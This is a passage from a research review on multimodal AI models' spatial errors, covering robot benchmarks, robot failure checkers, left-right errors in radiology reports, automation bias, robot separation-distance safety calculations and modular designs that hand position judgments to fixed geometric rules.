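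The models were also tested with different amounts of geometric information. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 with depth images and the cameras' positions and settings, 55.0 without depth, and 31.3 with only ordinary images. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 35.9, 31.4 and 9.1 under the same three conditions. The Astra comparison used one attempt per task, and depth made a larger difference in the main results (56.8 with it and 51.9 without). Still, losing the camera information lowered both models' scores much more than losing depth did. This fits the explanation for the depth results in TouchSafeBench, where the models also lacked precise camera positions.

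In physical trials on 19 tabletop tasks, Astra scored 80.5 out of 100, including 17 out of 20 for spatial understanding. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 53.5 overall, and π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model given ten hours of demonstrations per task, scored 47.8. This is good evidence that a current general-purpose model can handle many spatial tasks on a real robot. But the researchers designed the tasks themselves, and only the general-purpose models had depth cameras. Yuan and colleagues measured the four failure types only in simulation, where an attempt could last up to three hours. A robot working beside people would have less time to notice a bad measurement and measure again.

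### Does the robot go for the right object?

A robot can succeed at a task without understanding the spatial part of the instruction. If the second tool from the left was always the screwdriver during training, a robot that always picks up the screwdriver will appear to understand "second from the left". *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to detect this, entirely in simulation. It has 3,256 questions about household scenes, 1,240 requests to point to a target, 14 robot tasks that involve handling objects and 10 that involve moving to a destination.

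GPT-6 Astra answered 82.1% of the questions about single images correctly, Gemini 3 77.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 70.5%. Guessing would score 25%. The best open model scored 51.8%. Astra scored 74.4% on questions that required several views.

For the robot tasks, the researchers trained a vision-language-action model based on π₀.₅'s design and the small Qwen3.5-4B model. They counted an attempt as aimed at the right target if the robot completed the task or was clearly heading for the right object when time ran out. The robot aimed at the right target in 41.6% of 469 attempts with new layouts and instructions that reversed the spatial relation used in training. In 700 other attempts, which kept a layout from training but asked for a different object, it aimed at the right target 16.1% of the time and committed to a wrong one 70.0% of the time. In one case, the robot was told to reach for the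 largest food item, which was an oatmeal box, but it reached for the bag of chips it had learned to reach for in that scene.

The robot had learned what usually happens in a scene and repeated it regardless of the instruction, much as GPT-4o applied textbook anatomy to CT slices.

Marking the correct object in the camera image raised the rate of well-aimed attempts from 41.6% to 60.3% in new layouts, and from 16.1% to 38.0% in familiar layouts with a new target, so choosing the target was a large part of the difficulty. But even with the marker, the robot committed to a wrong target in 43.9% of the familiar-layout attempts, so the habit persisted.

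The controller used a small language model, and larger ones might do better. Chen and colleagues also had larger models write programs to control the robot, and tested the programs on the new layouts. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 completed 51.4% of attempts and chose a wrong target in 23.5%, while those by GPT-6 completed 47.3% and chose a wrong target in 23.0%. All the programs used the same separate models to find objects, which may have caused some of these errors.

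The robot tended to succeed more often on object-handling tasks where Qwen3.5-4B had higher perception scores. Across the 14 tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, depending on the controller and the type of question. But 14 tasks is a small sample, and there was little correlation for navigation. A high score on spatial questions is therefore weak evidence that a robot will act correctly.

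### What happens when the camera or the objects move?

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models that could already perform a standard set of simulated tasks, changing one condition at a time. The camera test changed the position, angle or field of view of the camera overlooking the scene. The layout test added objects or moved the target. The table shows success rates for some of the models.

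| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Layout | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 77.1% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 72.3% | 92.5% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 70.4% | 78.5% |
| π₀-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 70.3% | 67.7% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 34.3% | 80.0% |

Scores in unchanged conditions poorly predicted scores in changed ones. UniVLA and π₀ had nearly the same success rate before any changes, but UniVLA did far worse when the layout changed. A wrist camera helped OpenVLA-OFT greatly, probably because it moves with the gripper and shows the same close view wherever the other camera is.

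According to *AnyCamVLA* (2026), models are sensitive to camera movement because they work from flat images and lack information about the camera's position. A model can then learn to make a certain movement when a cup appears at a certain place in the picture. Once the camera moves, that place in the picture corresponds to a different place on the table.

The layout results also suggest that the models had memorised positions. Several models' success rates fell only slightly when Fei and colleagues added objects, but much more when they moved the target. In another test, the researchers changed the object named in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots usually went for the original object.

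Some failures after an object moves come from the component that generates movements rather than from poor perception. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a newer controller received the correct location of the target, but changes to the layout still lowered its success rate by 21.3 percentage points, to 67.3%, because this component had trouble with unfamiliar positions. The same controller's success rate fell by only 1.1 points when the background changed, but it dropped to 9.8% when the camera moved, so sensitivity to the camera was still a problem in 2026.

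*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven models under a broader set of disturbances, and they kept between 50% and 65% of their normal success rates. AVA-VLA succeeded slightly more often than CogACT in normal conditions (95.0% versus 94.0%) but less often when disturbed (49.7% versus 58.3%).

A new camera position can also cause failures in real robots, but the effect varies by task. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot had to handle headphones and their stand using a camera position absent from its training. It succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts after ordinary training on several views, and in 14 of 30 after training to act consistently across views. With the consistency training, it succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, a larger object whose hinge limits how it can move.

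### Thin, hidden and transparent objects

The headphone task also illustrates the problem of separating an object from its background. The same paper lists thin objects, poor visibility and ambiguous depth among the causes of the failures that remained. A thin headband covers few pixels, and a small error in judging its depth can make the gripper miss. But the trials did not compare thin and thick versions of the same object, so they do not show how much thinness contributed.

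Objects can also be partly hidden or out of view. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) describes physical trials in which people moved the cameras or held them by hand. The main causes of the remaining failures included targets at the edge of the picture and the robot blocking its own view. In Wang and colleagues' real recordings, a distant robot was often out of view because the person wearing the camera had turned away. GPT-5.5 still warned of an approach in 8 of 13 early-warning clips in which the robot stayed far away. It may have treated a robot it could not find as one that was coming closer.

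In *LIBERO-MOR*, the models kept an average of 78% of their normal success rate when an extra object was present, one of the milder disturbances. This does not establish that they can separate a target from clutter, because a controller that has memorised where the target usually is would also ignore new objects.

Pointing to a place in a photograph is a more direct test. *RoboRefer* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) used 200 real images and instructions such as placing an object between a pen holder and a keyboard, in line with the logo on a cup. The paper's own model, which has a separate depth encoder, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 17.4 points. It was also trained extensively on similar instructions, so depth may not be the main reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and this result is weak evidence about its successors.

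Glass is probably harder for models to detect than ordinary clutter, because a camera mostly captures what is behind it. Depth cameras can also measure the distance to the surface behind the glass instead of to the glass. None of these tests isolates transparent objects, so they can't show how often a model would send a robot into a glass door. A useful test would put a clear panel and an opaque one in the same position and compare the results.

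### Can a model catch another system's mistakes?

Some robot systems use a multimodal model to check each step, so the robot can try again if a step fails. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model for this purpose on more than 36,000 examples from simulation and real robots. Guardian can check a plan before the robot starts, or compare images from before and after a step.

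Some of Guardian's mistakes were basic spatial errors. In one example, it recognised that a pot had moved to the right-hand burner, but not that the pot was above the burner instead of below it. In another, it approved a faulty plan because it did not detect that an object was upside down. These are single cases, but the overall results show a similar weakness. On a mix of simulated and real images, Guardian caught 96% of the failures in which nothing had changed and 85% of those in which the robot had handled the wrong object, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state.

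A reviewer read 300 of Guardian's written explanations for real-robot images and found that most wrong answers began with an incorrect description of the images (between 68% and 93% on each of three tests). The rest began with faulty reasoning from a correct description. Guardian's final answer always matched its explanation, so even its wrong answers came with coherent arguments.

The researchers also added a checker to a real robot arm that had to put food in a box, arrange fruit and stack cups. In half of the trials, a person moved or swapped objects while the robot was working. The table gives combined results for the three tasks. The second row uses Guardian's base model, before the researchers trained it on robot failures.

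| Checker | Normal conditions | Objects moved or swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Model without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Both checkers helped greatly when someone interfered, because the robot could correct its course. But the checker without failure training lowered success in normal conditions on all three tasks. The total difference is small enough to be due to chance, but Pacaud and colleagues plausibly suggest that the model could not reliably distinguish success from failure. It may have made the robot repeat steps that had already worked. This problem was not apparent in simulation, where the same checker had raised the average success rate from 45% to 49%.

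## How could a spatial error lead to harm, and what stands in its way?

If a draft radiology report names the wrong side of the body, the error usually has to get past several people before it harms a patient. The radiologist, the referring doctor and the team performing a procedure can each catch it, but their checks are much weaker if they all rely on the same report. Robots have safeguards that don't depend on the multimodal model, such as laser scanners and force limits. These can stop a robot from hitting someone, but not from picking up the wrong object.

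Human error has led to well-documented cases of wrong-side surgery. A multimodal model's spatial error could plausibly cause serious harm too, but most of the evidence comes from stored images and simulations, which cannot show what would happen to a patient or a worker.

### From a draft report to a procedure

Suppose a patient has a stone blocking the left ureter, the tube between the kidney and the bladder. An AI model drafts the CT report and places the stone on the right. If nobody notices, a urologist may operate on the healthy side while the left kidney stays blocked.

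The radiologist can catch the error by comparing the draft with the scan before signing. This works well if the radiologist looks for the stone independently, but it can fail if they see a stone on the scan, see that the draft mentions one, and don't check the side. This slip is easier to make because a stone in the left ureter appears on the right of the picture.

Senior radiologists already routinely review and correct the reports that residents draft. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* found that "left" and "right" were among the words reviewers changed most often, whatever the specialty or type of scan. Reviewers therefore catch wrong sides, but they don't catch every error. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 95,582 reports that junior radiologists at a Chinese hospital had drafted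 and senior radiologists had reviewed. Of these, 4.6% still contained at least one error detectable from the text alone. This figure covers omissions, contradictions and typing mistakes as well as wrong sides.

Software can also check the text before the radiologist signs it. Some programs compare the report's "findings", which describe the scan, with its "impression", which gives the conclusions. Others compare the report with the doctor's order. Neither method would catch the error if the draft placed the stone on the right throughout and the order only asked for an abdominal CT. In *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*, Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same limitation in their own checker, which would miss a left rib fracture reported as a right one on a chest X-ray.

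Radiology reports that name the wrong side of the body sometimes repeat the error. Sangwaiya and colleagues studied 88 side errors that radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital had later corrected, and in 32 of them the side was wrong in both the findings and the impression, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists infrequently misidentify body side of lesion*. An AI draft may be even more likely to repeat an error, because a model builds on its own earlier text.

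The referring doctor can compare the report with the patient's symptoms. In Medical Xpress' *Side discrepancy errors in radiology reports rare but often clinically significant* (2009), Sangwaiya recommends doing this and checking the images too. Pain on the left would be a strong clue that a report of a stone on the right is wrong. But a small kidney tumour often causes no pain, and an unconscious patient cannot say where it hurts. In such cases, a doctor who reads only the report will see nothing wrong.

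The last check comes just before the procedure. In 2004, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, introduced a set of steps called the Universal Protocol. Staff verify the patient, procedure and site, mark the site on the body, and pause for a "time-out" before they begin.

These steps are good at catching a mismatch between the paperwork and the patient, but less useful when all the paperwork contains the same mistake. If the urologist's office copied "right" from the report onto the booking and the consent form, the team could follow every step and still mark the wrong side. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Applying the Universal Protocol to Improve Patient Safety in Radiology Services* (2011) lists inaccurate orders and scheduling among the problems that exposed radiology patients to potential harm.

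A team that opens the scan itself has a more independent check, as long as the scan is labelled correctly. AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm could reduce wrong side medical mistakes* describes missing or incorrect side information on X-rays as a contributing factor in wrong-side procedures.

### How often people get the side wrong

Estimates of human error vary more than a hundredfold, mostly because researchers looked for errors in different ways. In 2007, radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital corrected the side in 88 of about 1.07 million reports. When Sangwaiya and colleagues searched one month's reports for "left" and "right" and looked for contradictions, they found uncorrected errors in 0.26%, about 30 times the corrected rate. They estimated that self-reports and surveys might understate medical errors by a factor of 20 or more.

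*Process improvement for reducing side discrepancies in radiology reports* (Digumarthy, Vining and colleagues, 2018) later compared the findings with the impression in chest imaging reports at the same hospital. Weng and colleagues compared X-ray reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital with the doctors' orders, and also looked for contradictions within each report.

| Reports | What counted as an error | Share with an error |
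|---|---|---|
| 1,065,322 of all kinds (Health Imaging) | A side that a radiologist later corrected | 0.008% |
| 47,876 of chest imaging (Digumarthy and colleagues) | Findings and impression disagree | 0.07% |
| 13,821 from one month (Health Imaging) | An uncorrected contradiction about the side | 0.26% |
| 10,000 of X-rays whose order named a side (Weng and colleagues) | Report contradicts the order or itself | 1.20% |

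Digumarthy and colleagues report a rate of 0.0007%, but 33 errors in 47,876 reports is 0.07%. The 1.20% figure covers only X-rays whose orders specified a side, many of them of limbs and joints, so it is not typical of all radiology. The rate was 0.57% for reports on a single order and 1.47% for reports that combined several. None of the researchers compared every report with its images, so they would have missed most errors in which the text was consistent but wrong.

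Most reports that name the wrong side probably do no harm. In Digumarthy and colleagues' study, radiologists never corrected 28 of the 33 errors, yet the patients' records showed no ill effects. But the sample is small. Even if 9% of such errors caused harm, about 5% of samples this size would contain no harmful ones. Health Imaging's account of the earlier study gives two figures for the share of errors that were clinically important, 70.9% and about 50%. By either figure, many errors could have affected treatment, although the account doesn't report how many did.

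Such an error can cause severe harm if it leads to an operation. Weng and colleagues cite cases in which surgeons removed a patient's only working kidney, amputated the wrong limb or removed a healthy testicle instead of the one with cancer.

England counts wrong-side operations among its "never events", serious incidents that existing precautions should prevent. Provisional NHS England data include 403 incidents between April 2025 and March 2026 that appeared to meet this definition. Patient Safety Learning's *Gloves left inside patients and accidental organ removal among 403 'never' mistakes* (2026) reports that 166 of these involved wrong-site surgery, including 40 in which the wrong side or part of the body was treated.

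The Joint Commission in the United States received 127 reports of wrong surgery in 2024 (Danford, 2025, *Patient falls, wrong surgeries, care delays lead rise in sentinel events*). About two-thirds were at the wrong site, and more than half of those (over 40 cases) involved the wrong side. Of all 127 cases, 51% caused severe temporary harm and 36% permanent harm, but none caused a death.

Some of the procedures done on the wrong side are fairly minor. AORN's *Make All Surgeries the Right Ones* quotes the Joint Commission's finding that nerve blocks and pain injections made up 33% of the wrong-side cases. Urologic procedures, such as placing a stent in a ureter, made up another 13%.

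These are counts of reported incidents, without the number of operations performed, so they do not give the risk per operation. They also do not show how many of the mistakes began with a radiology report. A surgical team can confuse left and right in the operating room even when the report is correct.

### Do readers notice when the AI is wrong?

A radiologist who checks every draft carefully would catch most wrong-side errors, so automation bias, the tendency to trust automated suggestions too much, matters a great deal. In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI product would suggest a BI-RADS category, which expresses how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

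*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly.

| Readers | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results are strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead even experts. The radiologists had advice in both conditions, so the results do not show how much worse they did compared with reading alone. Correct suggestions may have caused some of the gap by raising the higher scores. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases, which gave readers who noticed good reason to become suspicious. Readers might trust a real product more if it was usually right, and its rare errors could then be harder to catch.

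*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* gives a more direct measure, because its participants read X-rays before and after seeing the AI's yes-or-no answer and heatmap. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback (9.6 points).

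This experiment comes closer to testing a spatial error than the mammogram study, because the heatmap points to a place on the X-ray. But the researchers scored the diagnosis, not the location. Two other experiments don't answer the question of side either. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gave radiologists incorrect results about whether a chest X-ray needed a follow-up CT. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used brain scans on which real software had marked aneurysms that were not there.

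A wrong side may be easier to notice than a wrong BI-RADS category, because anyone can check the side by looking at the image, while the category is a judgment about how suspicious a finding is. But a radiologist who agrees with the diagnosis may pay little attention to the word "right" in front of it. Researchers could test this by inserting wrong sides into otherwise accurate drafts and counting how many radiologists sign them uncorrected.

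Warning people about the risk may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes evidence that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* also suggests that fluent, confident text is more persuasive than a score alone, but presents this as plausible but untested. This effect would matter particularly for models that write whole reports.

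### Estimating the chance of harm

The chance that a draft leads to a wrong-side procedure is the chance of the initial error multiplied by the chance that it survives each later step. If each letter stands for an event in the table below,

P(harm) = P(E) × P(R | E) × P(A | E, R) × P(F | E, R, A) × P(T | E, R, A, F).

The bar means "given that", so P(R | E) is the chance that the radiologist signs the report given that the draft is wrong. The probabilities in the table are illustrative and do not come from a study.

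| Event | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| E: The draft puts a finding on the wrong side | 1% |
| R: The radiologist signs it | 20% |
| A: The finding calls for a procedure on one side | 5% |
| F: The referring doctor misses the error | 30% |
| T: The procedure team misses it | 10% |

The result is

0.01 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.000003,

or three wrong-side procedures per million drafts. The risk to any one patient is tiny, but a system that drafted ten million reports a year would cause about 30 such procedures. This leaves out other kinds of harm, such as a delay in treating the correct side.

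The conditions in the formula matter because a failure at one step can make failure at the next more likely. Suppose that radiologists trust the system and sign 60% of the wrong drafts instead of 20%. The procedure team also checks the side only against paperwork copied from the report, and misses half of the errors that reach it instead of 10%. With the same model error rate, the total rises fifteenfold, from 30 to 450.

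Multiplying together the rates at which each group misses errors in general would therefore be a mistake. A procedure team might catch 90% of all wrong-side bookings, because most are clerical slips that contradict another document, but catch very few of those that began with a wrong report. Checks against the scan or the patient's symptoms are more valuable than further checks against the paperwork.

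### Why a robot can stop without understanding the scene

The main safeguards around a robot, such as laser scanners, don't depend on the multimodal model. They slow or stop the robot even if the model has classified the scene as safe. Wang and colleagues describe the safeguards in the robot standards as relying mainly on local sensing and control, without interpreting several camera views or judging whether a situation is becoming dangerous. The safeguards remain independent only if the model cannot override the stop or resize the zone that triggers it.

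ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets out how to calculate the protective separation distance. This is how far away a person must be for the robot to stop before contact:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

- S_h is the distance the person covers from the moment the sensor could detect them until the robot has stopped.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers during the system's reaction time, before it starts to brake.
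- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, which allows for a part of the body, such as an outstretched arm, reaching into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

Consider a person who walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 metre per second. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop and travels 0.15 metres while doing so. If T is the reaction time in seconds, the first three terms are

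S_h + S_r + S_s = 1.6(T + 0.3) + 1.0T + 0.15.

| Reaction time | Person's movement | Robot's movement before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.89 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.28 m | 0.50 m | 0.15 m | 1.93 m |
| 1.0 s | 2.08 m | 1.00 m | 0.15 m | 3.23 m |

The remaining three terms would increase each total. Each additional tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres, because both the person and the robot keep moving. With a reaction time of one second, the robot would have to start reacting when the person was more than three metres away, which would make close cooperation impossible at these speeds.

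This is a serious problem for any plan to replace a scanner with a large multimodal model. In TouchSafeBench, the images came at most 0.67 seconds before the robot hit the person. If a robot needed 0.3 seconds to stop, the model would have less than 0.4 seconds to receive the images, produce an answer and trigger the brakes, and even a correct warning after that would not prevent the collision.

If a faster model also supplied the person's position, its errors would still increase Z_d. GPT-5.5's poor distance estimates suggest that this allowance would have to be large. The formula also assumes that the system detects the person, so no extra margin would make up for a model that outputs "safe" and never triggers the brakes.

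### What these safeguards miss

A robot can move slowly, stay clear of everyone and still do the wrong thing. For example, a robot in a hospital store might be told to fetch the vial on the left but pick up the one on the right. The scanner would detect nothing unusual, because no one is too close. Whether the mistake hurts a patient would then depend on whether the nurse who checks the label notices it, much as the harm from a report that names the wrong side depends on whether its readers notice. The tendency that Chen and colleagues found in simulation, to reach for a familiar object despite a new instruction, would produce this kind of error.

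A safeguard may also not cover what the robot is about to hit. A typical laser scanner sweeps a flat plane at a fixed height, so it can detect a person's legs but miss a shelf or tabletop above that plane. Separation monitoring exists mainly to protect people, but the models in TouchSafeBench had the most trouble with collisions between the robot and its surroundings. Those collisions could still injure someone, for example if the robot knocks a pan of hot oil off a counter.

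Force limits reduce the danger of contact, but how much they help depends on what touches the person. A push that would be harmless from a padded arm could cause a serious injury if the gripper held a knife. If the model mistook the blade for the handle, the arm might pass the knife to a person blade first while staying within its speed and force limits.

Some robots have to touch people, so a rule that keeps them away from people cannot apply at the point of contact. The ultrasound robot that United Imaging Intelligence demonstrated, for example, has to press a probe against the patient. A force limit would stop it from pressing too hard, but not from scanning the left kidney when the doctor had asked for the right. If software then labelled the images "right kidney", the radiologist would not find the mistake by comparing the draft report with the images.

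### Documented harm and plausible harm

Human wrong-side errors have caused documented injuries, and multimodal models have made spatial errors in tests, but the evidence above includes no case in which a model's spatial error injured someone. Wolf and colleagues describe wrong-side procedures, spine surgery at the wrong level and failures to notice that a tumour was close to a blood vessel as results of mistakes by radiologists. Their warning that models could cause misdiagnoses in patients with unusual anatomy is a reasonable prediction from their experiment, which used stored scans and involved no treatment.

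The robot evidence has a similar limitation, since the collisions in TouchSafeBench were simulated. In physical trials, robots have failed at tasks and reached for the wrong place, but mostly with harmless objects such as cups and fruit.

The figures for wrong-side surgery in England and the United States classify cases by what went wrong in the procedure, so they do not show whether the team relied on a report drafted by AI.

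A lack of reported injuries would not be strong evidence of safety. If a radiologist corrects a model's draft report, the error may not appear in any incident database. If the radiologist signs the draft with the error still in it, an investigator may reasonably attribute the mistake to the radiologist. A hospital can tell how the error began only if it keeps the original draft alongside the signed report. Robot operators have the same problem if they keep a video of a collision but not the model's output.

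### Could an imperfect tool still reduce errors?

People already report findings on the wrong side, so a drafting model does not have to be perfect to improve on current practice. It has to leave fewer errors in signed reports than radiologists working alone. If h is the share of signed reports with a wrong side today, e the share of AI drafts with one, and s the share of those wrong drafts that radiologists sign, the number of errors falls when

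e × s < h.

This ignores any new errors that radiologists introduce while editing. If the human rate is 0.26% and radiologists sign 20% of wrong drafts, the model would have to put a finding on the wrong side in fewer than 1.3% of drafts. If they signed 60% of wrong drafts, the limit would be about 0.43%. Stronger automation bias therefore requires a more accurate model. MIRP scores cannot be used for e because they are based on the picture's frame.

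The X-ray experiment with heatmaps supports the case for using imperfect tools. Participants gained 13.4 points when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong. If those averages held at any level of AI accuracy, readers would benefit overall as long as the AI was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, the threshold would be about 42%. These thresholds are low, but the calculation gives every mistake the same weight, and a few wrong-side operations could outweigh many small improvements in diagnosis.

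AI may be more useful for checking a radiologist's report than for writing the first draft, because the radiologist will already have formed an independent opinion. Weng and colleagues tested this kind of checking on report text. Their best method used GPT-4o to extract body parts and sides from a report, then applied fixed rules to find contradictions. On 1,804 real reports from a separate hospital branch, it caught 16 of 18 side errors and raised seven false alarms.

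GPT-4o alone also caught 16, but it raised 57 false alarms. On an artificial test in which half of the reports contained errors, 98% of its alarms had been correct, compared with 22% on the real reports. When only 1% of reports contain an error, even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones, and radiologists may start to ignore the warnings.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues provide more recent evidence for such checks. The language model Qwen3 identified 96% of the errors in 300 faulty reports, while three radiologists identified between 45% and 67%. Qwen3 took about six seconds per report, roughly a tenth of the radiologists' time. This comparison could not measure false alarms because every report contained an error. But in the full set of 95,582 reports, 90% of those Qwen3 flagged did contain an error.

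The radiologists in that comparison had no access to the scans, so the results do not show that Qwen3 would outperform them in normal work. Qwen3 also read only text, so it could catch a contradiction between "left" and "right" but not a side that was wrong throughout. Its success is little evidence that a multimodal model can find the correct side on an image.

Simple changes can help too. When Digumarthy and colleagues gave radiologists a 15-minute talk about left-right errors, the number of errors did not fall. They then set the dictation software to print RIGHT and LEFT in capitals, and errors fell to 0.9 a week, from 2.5 a week at the start of the study. The follow-up lasted only seven weeks and included six errors, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, a drafting model has to be worth its risks even in a department that already uses such measures.

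Even at equal error rates, mistakes by models could be more dangerous than mistakes by people. In the study by Digumarthy and colleagues, radiologists confused left and right about equally often in each direction (18 and 15 times), mostly in complicated reports that named a side many times. These errors look like isolated slips, and because they left a contradiction between two sections of the report, a careful reader or a simple program could find them.

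A model's errors could instead be systematic, affecting almost every patient with reversed organs or every scan from a hospital with an unusual display convention. The average error rate across all hospitals might still look low, even if nearly all the errors fell on a small group of patients.

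## Can the weakness be designed around?

Developers can avoid many left-right errors by not using the multimodal model to judge position. In one system for CT slices, a language model only interprets the question, a detector finds the organs, and a fixed rule compares their coordinates. This raised accuracy from about 52% to 94%, but the system can only answer questions about the organs and relations its designers included. Further training, reference images and training to abstain have also produced large gains, but each was tested on a different task, so the results do not show which remedy is best.

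### Letting fixed geometry decide

In the marker experiments on CT, GPT-4o compared two labelled positions fairly well but did much worse when the question named organs. This suggests giving the naming and the comparing to separate components. In August 2026, Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification*, described an "agent" that does this, meaning a program in which a language model calls on other software. Given a CT slice and the question "Is the liver left of the spleen?", it works in four steps:

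1. A simple parser turns the question into the triple (liver, left of, spleen). If the parser fails, a vision-language model does the conversion.
2. The software matches each organ name to one of the 61 structures that the detector knows. If there is no match, the agent returns an invalid result and records why.
3. The detector, a network of the YOLO type that draws boxes around objects, looks for the liver and the spleen. The agent keeps the box with the highest confidence for each.
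4. A fixed rule compares the centres of the two boxes. If x is the distance from the left edge of the picture, the answer is "yes" when x_liver < x_spleen.

Suppose the slice is 512 pixels wide, with the liver's centre at x = 180 and the spleen's at x = 390. Since 180 is less than 390, the agent answers "yes". If someone mirrors the slice, the centres move to 331 and 121, and the answer correctly becomes "no". The last step compares coordinates, so textbook anatomy cannot change its result. It could still affect the detector, for example if the detector told the left kidney from the right by its usual place in the picture.

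The researchers tested the agent on 938 questions from MIRP about patients whose scans were not in the detector's training data. They gave the same prompt to two vision-language models directly and to agents built around those models.

| Model | Asked directly | As part of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 51.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.6% | 94.1% |

Both agents use the same detector and rule, so the 2.5-point difference between them probably comes from how well each model interpreted the questions.

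#### Where the remaining errors came from

The better agent got 55 questions wrong. In 28 cases, the detector placed a box badly enough to reverse the answer, and in 12 it missed an organ. In the other 15, the agent extracted the wrong organ or relation from the question. A perfect detector would therefore have raised accuracy to about 98.4%, while perfect interpretation of the questions would have raised it to at most 95.7%. With a model that answers directly, a developer has no comparable way to tell which part to improve.

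The geometry also shows which answers are most at risk. If the detector misplaces the two centres by e_A and e_B pixels, the agent calculates their separation as

(x_B − x_A) + (e_B − e_A).

The answer is wrong only if the errors are large enough to change the sign of this sum, which is unlikely when the organs are 210 pixels apart but can easily happen when they are 5 pixels apart. A hospital could therefore have the agent decline to answer when the separation is smaller than the detector's usual error. Some of the 28 errors may also come from using boxes, because MIRP's correct answers are based on the centres of organ outlines. The centre of a box around a curved organ can be some distance from the centre of its outline.

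The agent's handling of the 12 missed organs suggests a design flaw. Abel and colleagues report no invalid outputs, so the agent seems to have answered "yes" or "no" even when it had not found one of the organs. If it did, some of those answers were probably right by luck, and the detector may have missed more than 12 organs. A clinical version should instead report that it could not find the organ.

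#### What the comparison leaves open

Abel and colleagues attribute the gain to explicit, modular reasoning, but training may also explain it. The detector learned from 421,023 labelled examples, many from the same collection as the test, while the two models answering directly had no training on the task. A fairer comparison would train Qwen2-VL on the same scans and then ask it directly. Both models are also small and fairly old, so the result does not show how far the agent would outperform a leading 2026 model.

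The agent can compare only two structures at a time, on a single slice rather than a whole 3D scan. It cannot determine distance, overlap or whether one structure lies inside another. It also gives directions relative to the image, while doctors usually give them relative to the patient. Another fixed rule could convert between the two, but only if the file records the patient's orientation.

### A language model that assigns the work

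The language model has a larger role in *MedVersa* (2024), a preprint that led to a paper in NEJM AI in March 2026. The system it describes covers chest X-rays, CT scans and photographs of skin. The language model interprets the request and passes tasks such as outlining an organ to a vision module. It learns to do this during training and also writes the reports.

Radiologists in the NEJM AI evaluation judged MedVersa's chest X-ray reports clinically equivalent to human-written ones 64% of the time overall and 91% of the time for normal X-rays, according to *LAB ACTIVITY* (2026), a news page from Rajpurkar Lab, the group behind the system. In the preprint, MedVersa's reports matched or beat human reports in 71% of all cases and were better in 95% of normal ones. The evaluations may have used different criteria, but the journal figures are safer to cite.

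The result for abnormal X-rays must be lower than 64%. If a share n of the X-rays was normal, the rate for the rest is

(0.64 − 0.91n) / (1 − n),

which is 37% if half were normal. This matters for spatial errors because a report on a normal chest has few findings to put on the wrong side. The radiologists also judged whole reports, so their ratings do not show how often MedVersa confused left and right.

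The preprint gives more direct evidence about location. MedVersa's boxes for 33 chest conditions had an average overlap (IoU) of 0.303 with the reference boxes, compared with 0.278 for YOLOv5, a detector built only for such tasks. Neither score is high, and the reference boxes are rough. Software placed boxes around anatomical regions using a standard atlas, then gave each disease the box of the region that the report linked to it, so a model could score well by finding the right region without finding the disease.

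Adding detection and outlining tasks to training on images and text improved results by an average of 4.1%, and adding text to training on detection and outlining improved them by 3.3%. This modestly supports the idea that training a model to locate things makes it better at describing them.

### More training, reference images and 3D input

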